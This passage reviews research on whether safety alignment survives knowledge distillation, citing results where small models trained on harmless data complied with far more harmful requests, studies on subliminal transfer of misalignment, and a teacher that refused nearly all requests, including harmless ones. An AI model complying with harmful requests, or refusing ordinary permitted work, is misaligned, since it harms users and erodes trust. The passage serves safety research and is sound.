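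In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used ordinary, harmless instructions to distill larger safety-trained models into smaller ones that already had safety training. Afterwards, the small models complied with more harmful requests. On the tests where each did worst, the compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 16% to 51% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. The changes were small on some other tests.

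The teachers' safety training did not protect the students, but the teachers may not have caused most of the damage. When the researchers trained Gemma on the reference answers without a teacher, its rate on the same test reached 53%. Evidently, further training on harmless material can weaken refusals by itself.

These results came from examples in the usual chat format, which has markers separating the user's message from the reply. Without the markers, Gemma's rate rose only to 19%. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the student's format, but in their figures for Llama and Gemma, the largest losses came when both teacher and student used the chat format, and losses were small when only one of them did.

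Safety held up better in König, Kazmi and colleagues' *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), where teacher and student were copies of the same model. Students trained on a safe teacher's harmless answers stayed almost as safe as the teacher, possibly because they were imitating a model identical to themselves. When the researchers had weakened the teacher's refusals enough, its students lost some of theirs too.

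The clearest example of safety failing to pass from teacher to student is in a medical study, *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025). A student trained on a safety-trained medical model's answers gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts more often than either its teacher or the model it had started from. However, the teacher was not especially safe, and the test had only 50 prompts.

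Developers can get better results by deliberately trying to transmit safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones, and reports that the student learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. Success still varies, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which trained students on teachers' reasoning about safety, found gaps between teacher and student that the teacher's size or ability did not predict.

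If misalignment can pass through lists of numbers, good behaviour might be able to as well. The clearest test would be to take a base model with no safety training, train it on harmless answers from its own safety-trained version, and see whether it starts refusing harmful requests. None of these experiments did that, because the students either already had safety training, learned from a different model, or received examples meant to teach safety. Until someone runs that test, a developer has no good reason to assume that a student trained on a careful model's answers will also be careful.
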